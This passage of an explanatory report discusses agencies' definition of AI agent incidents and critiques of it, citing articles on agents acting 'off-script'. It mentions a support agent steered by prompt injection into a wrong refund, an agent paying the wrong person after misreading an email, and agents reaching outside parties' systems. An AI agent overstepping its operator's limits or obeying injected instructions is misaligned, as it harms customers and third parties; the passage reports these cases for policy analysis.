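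The agencies also define a new kind of incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action resulting from prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it, so the support agent's wrong refund would not qualify. If the agent instead misread a harmless email thread and paid a customer's brother, the payment might qualify if somebody considered it significant. The retailer would need to investigate both cases in much the same way, so it shouldn't use this definition to decide which wrong payments to record.

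TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices are for organisations that train, test or deploy such agents, not for the outsiders whose systems the agents reach. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October affected an outside party. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the two organisations that learned of their breaches from Anthropic were outsiders of the kind he describes. He recommends that companies keep their own logs of what agents do to their systems, stored where the agents cannot reach them. The agencies ask developers to disclose incidents publicly as early as feasible, where appropriate, but the practices are voluntary, so a developer could still wait four months, as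 Google did.
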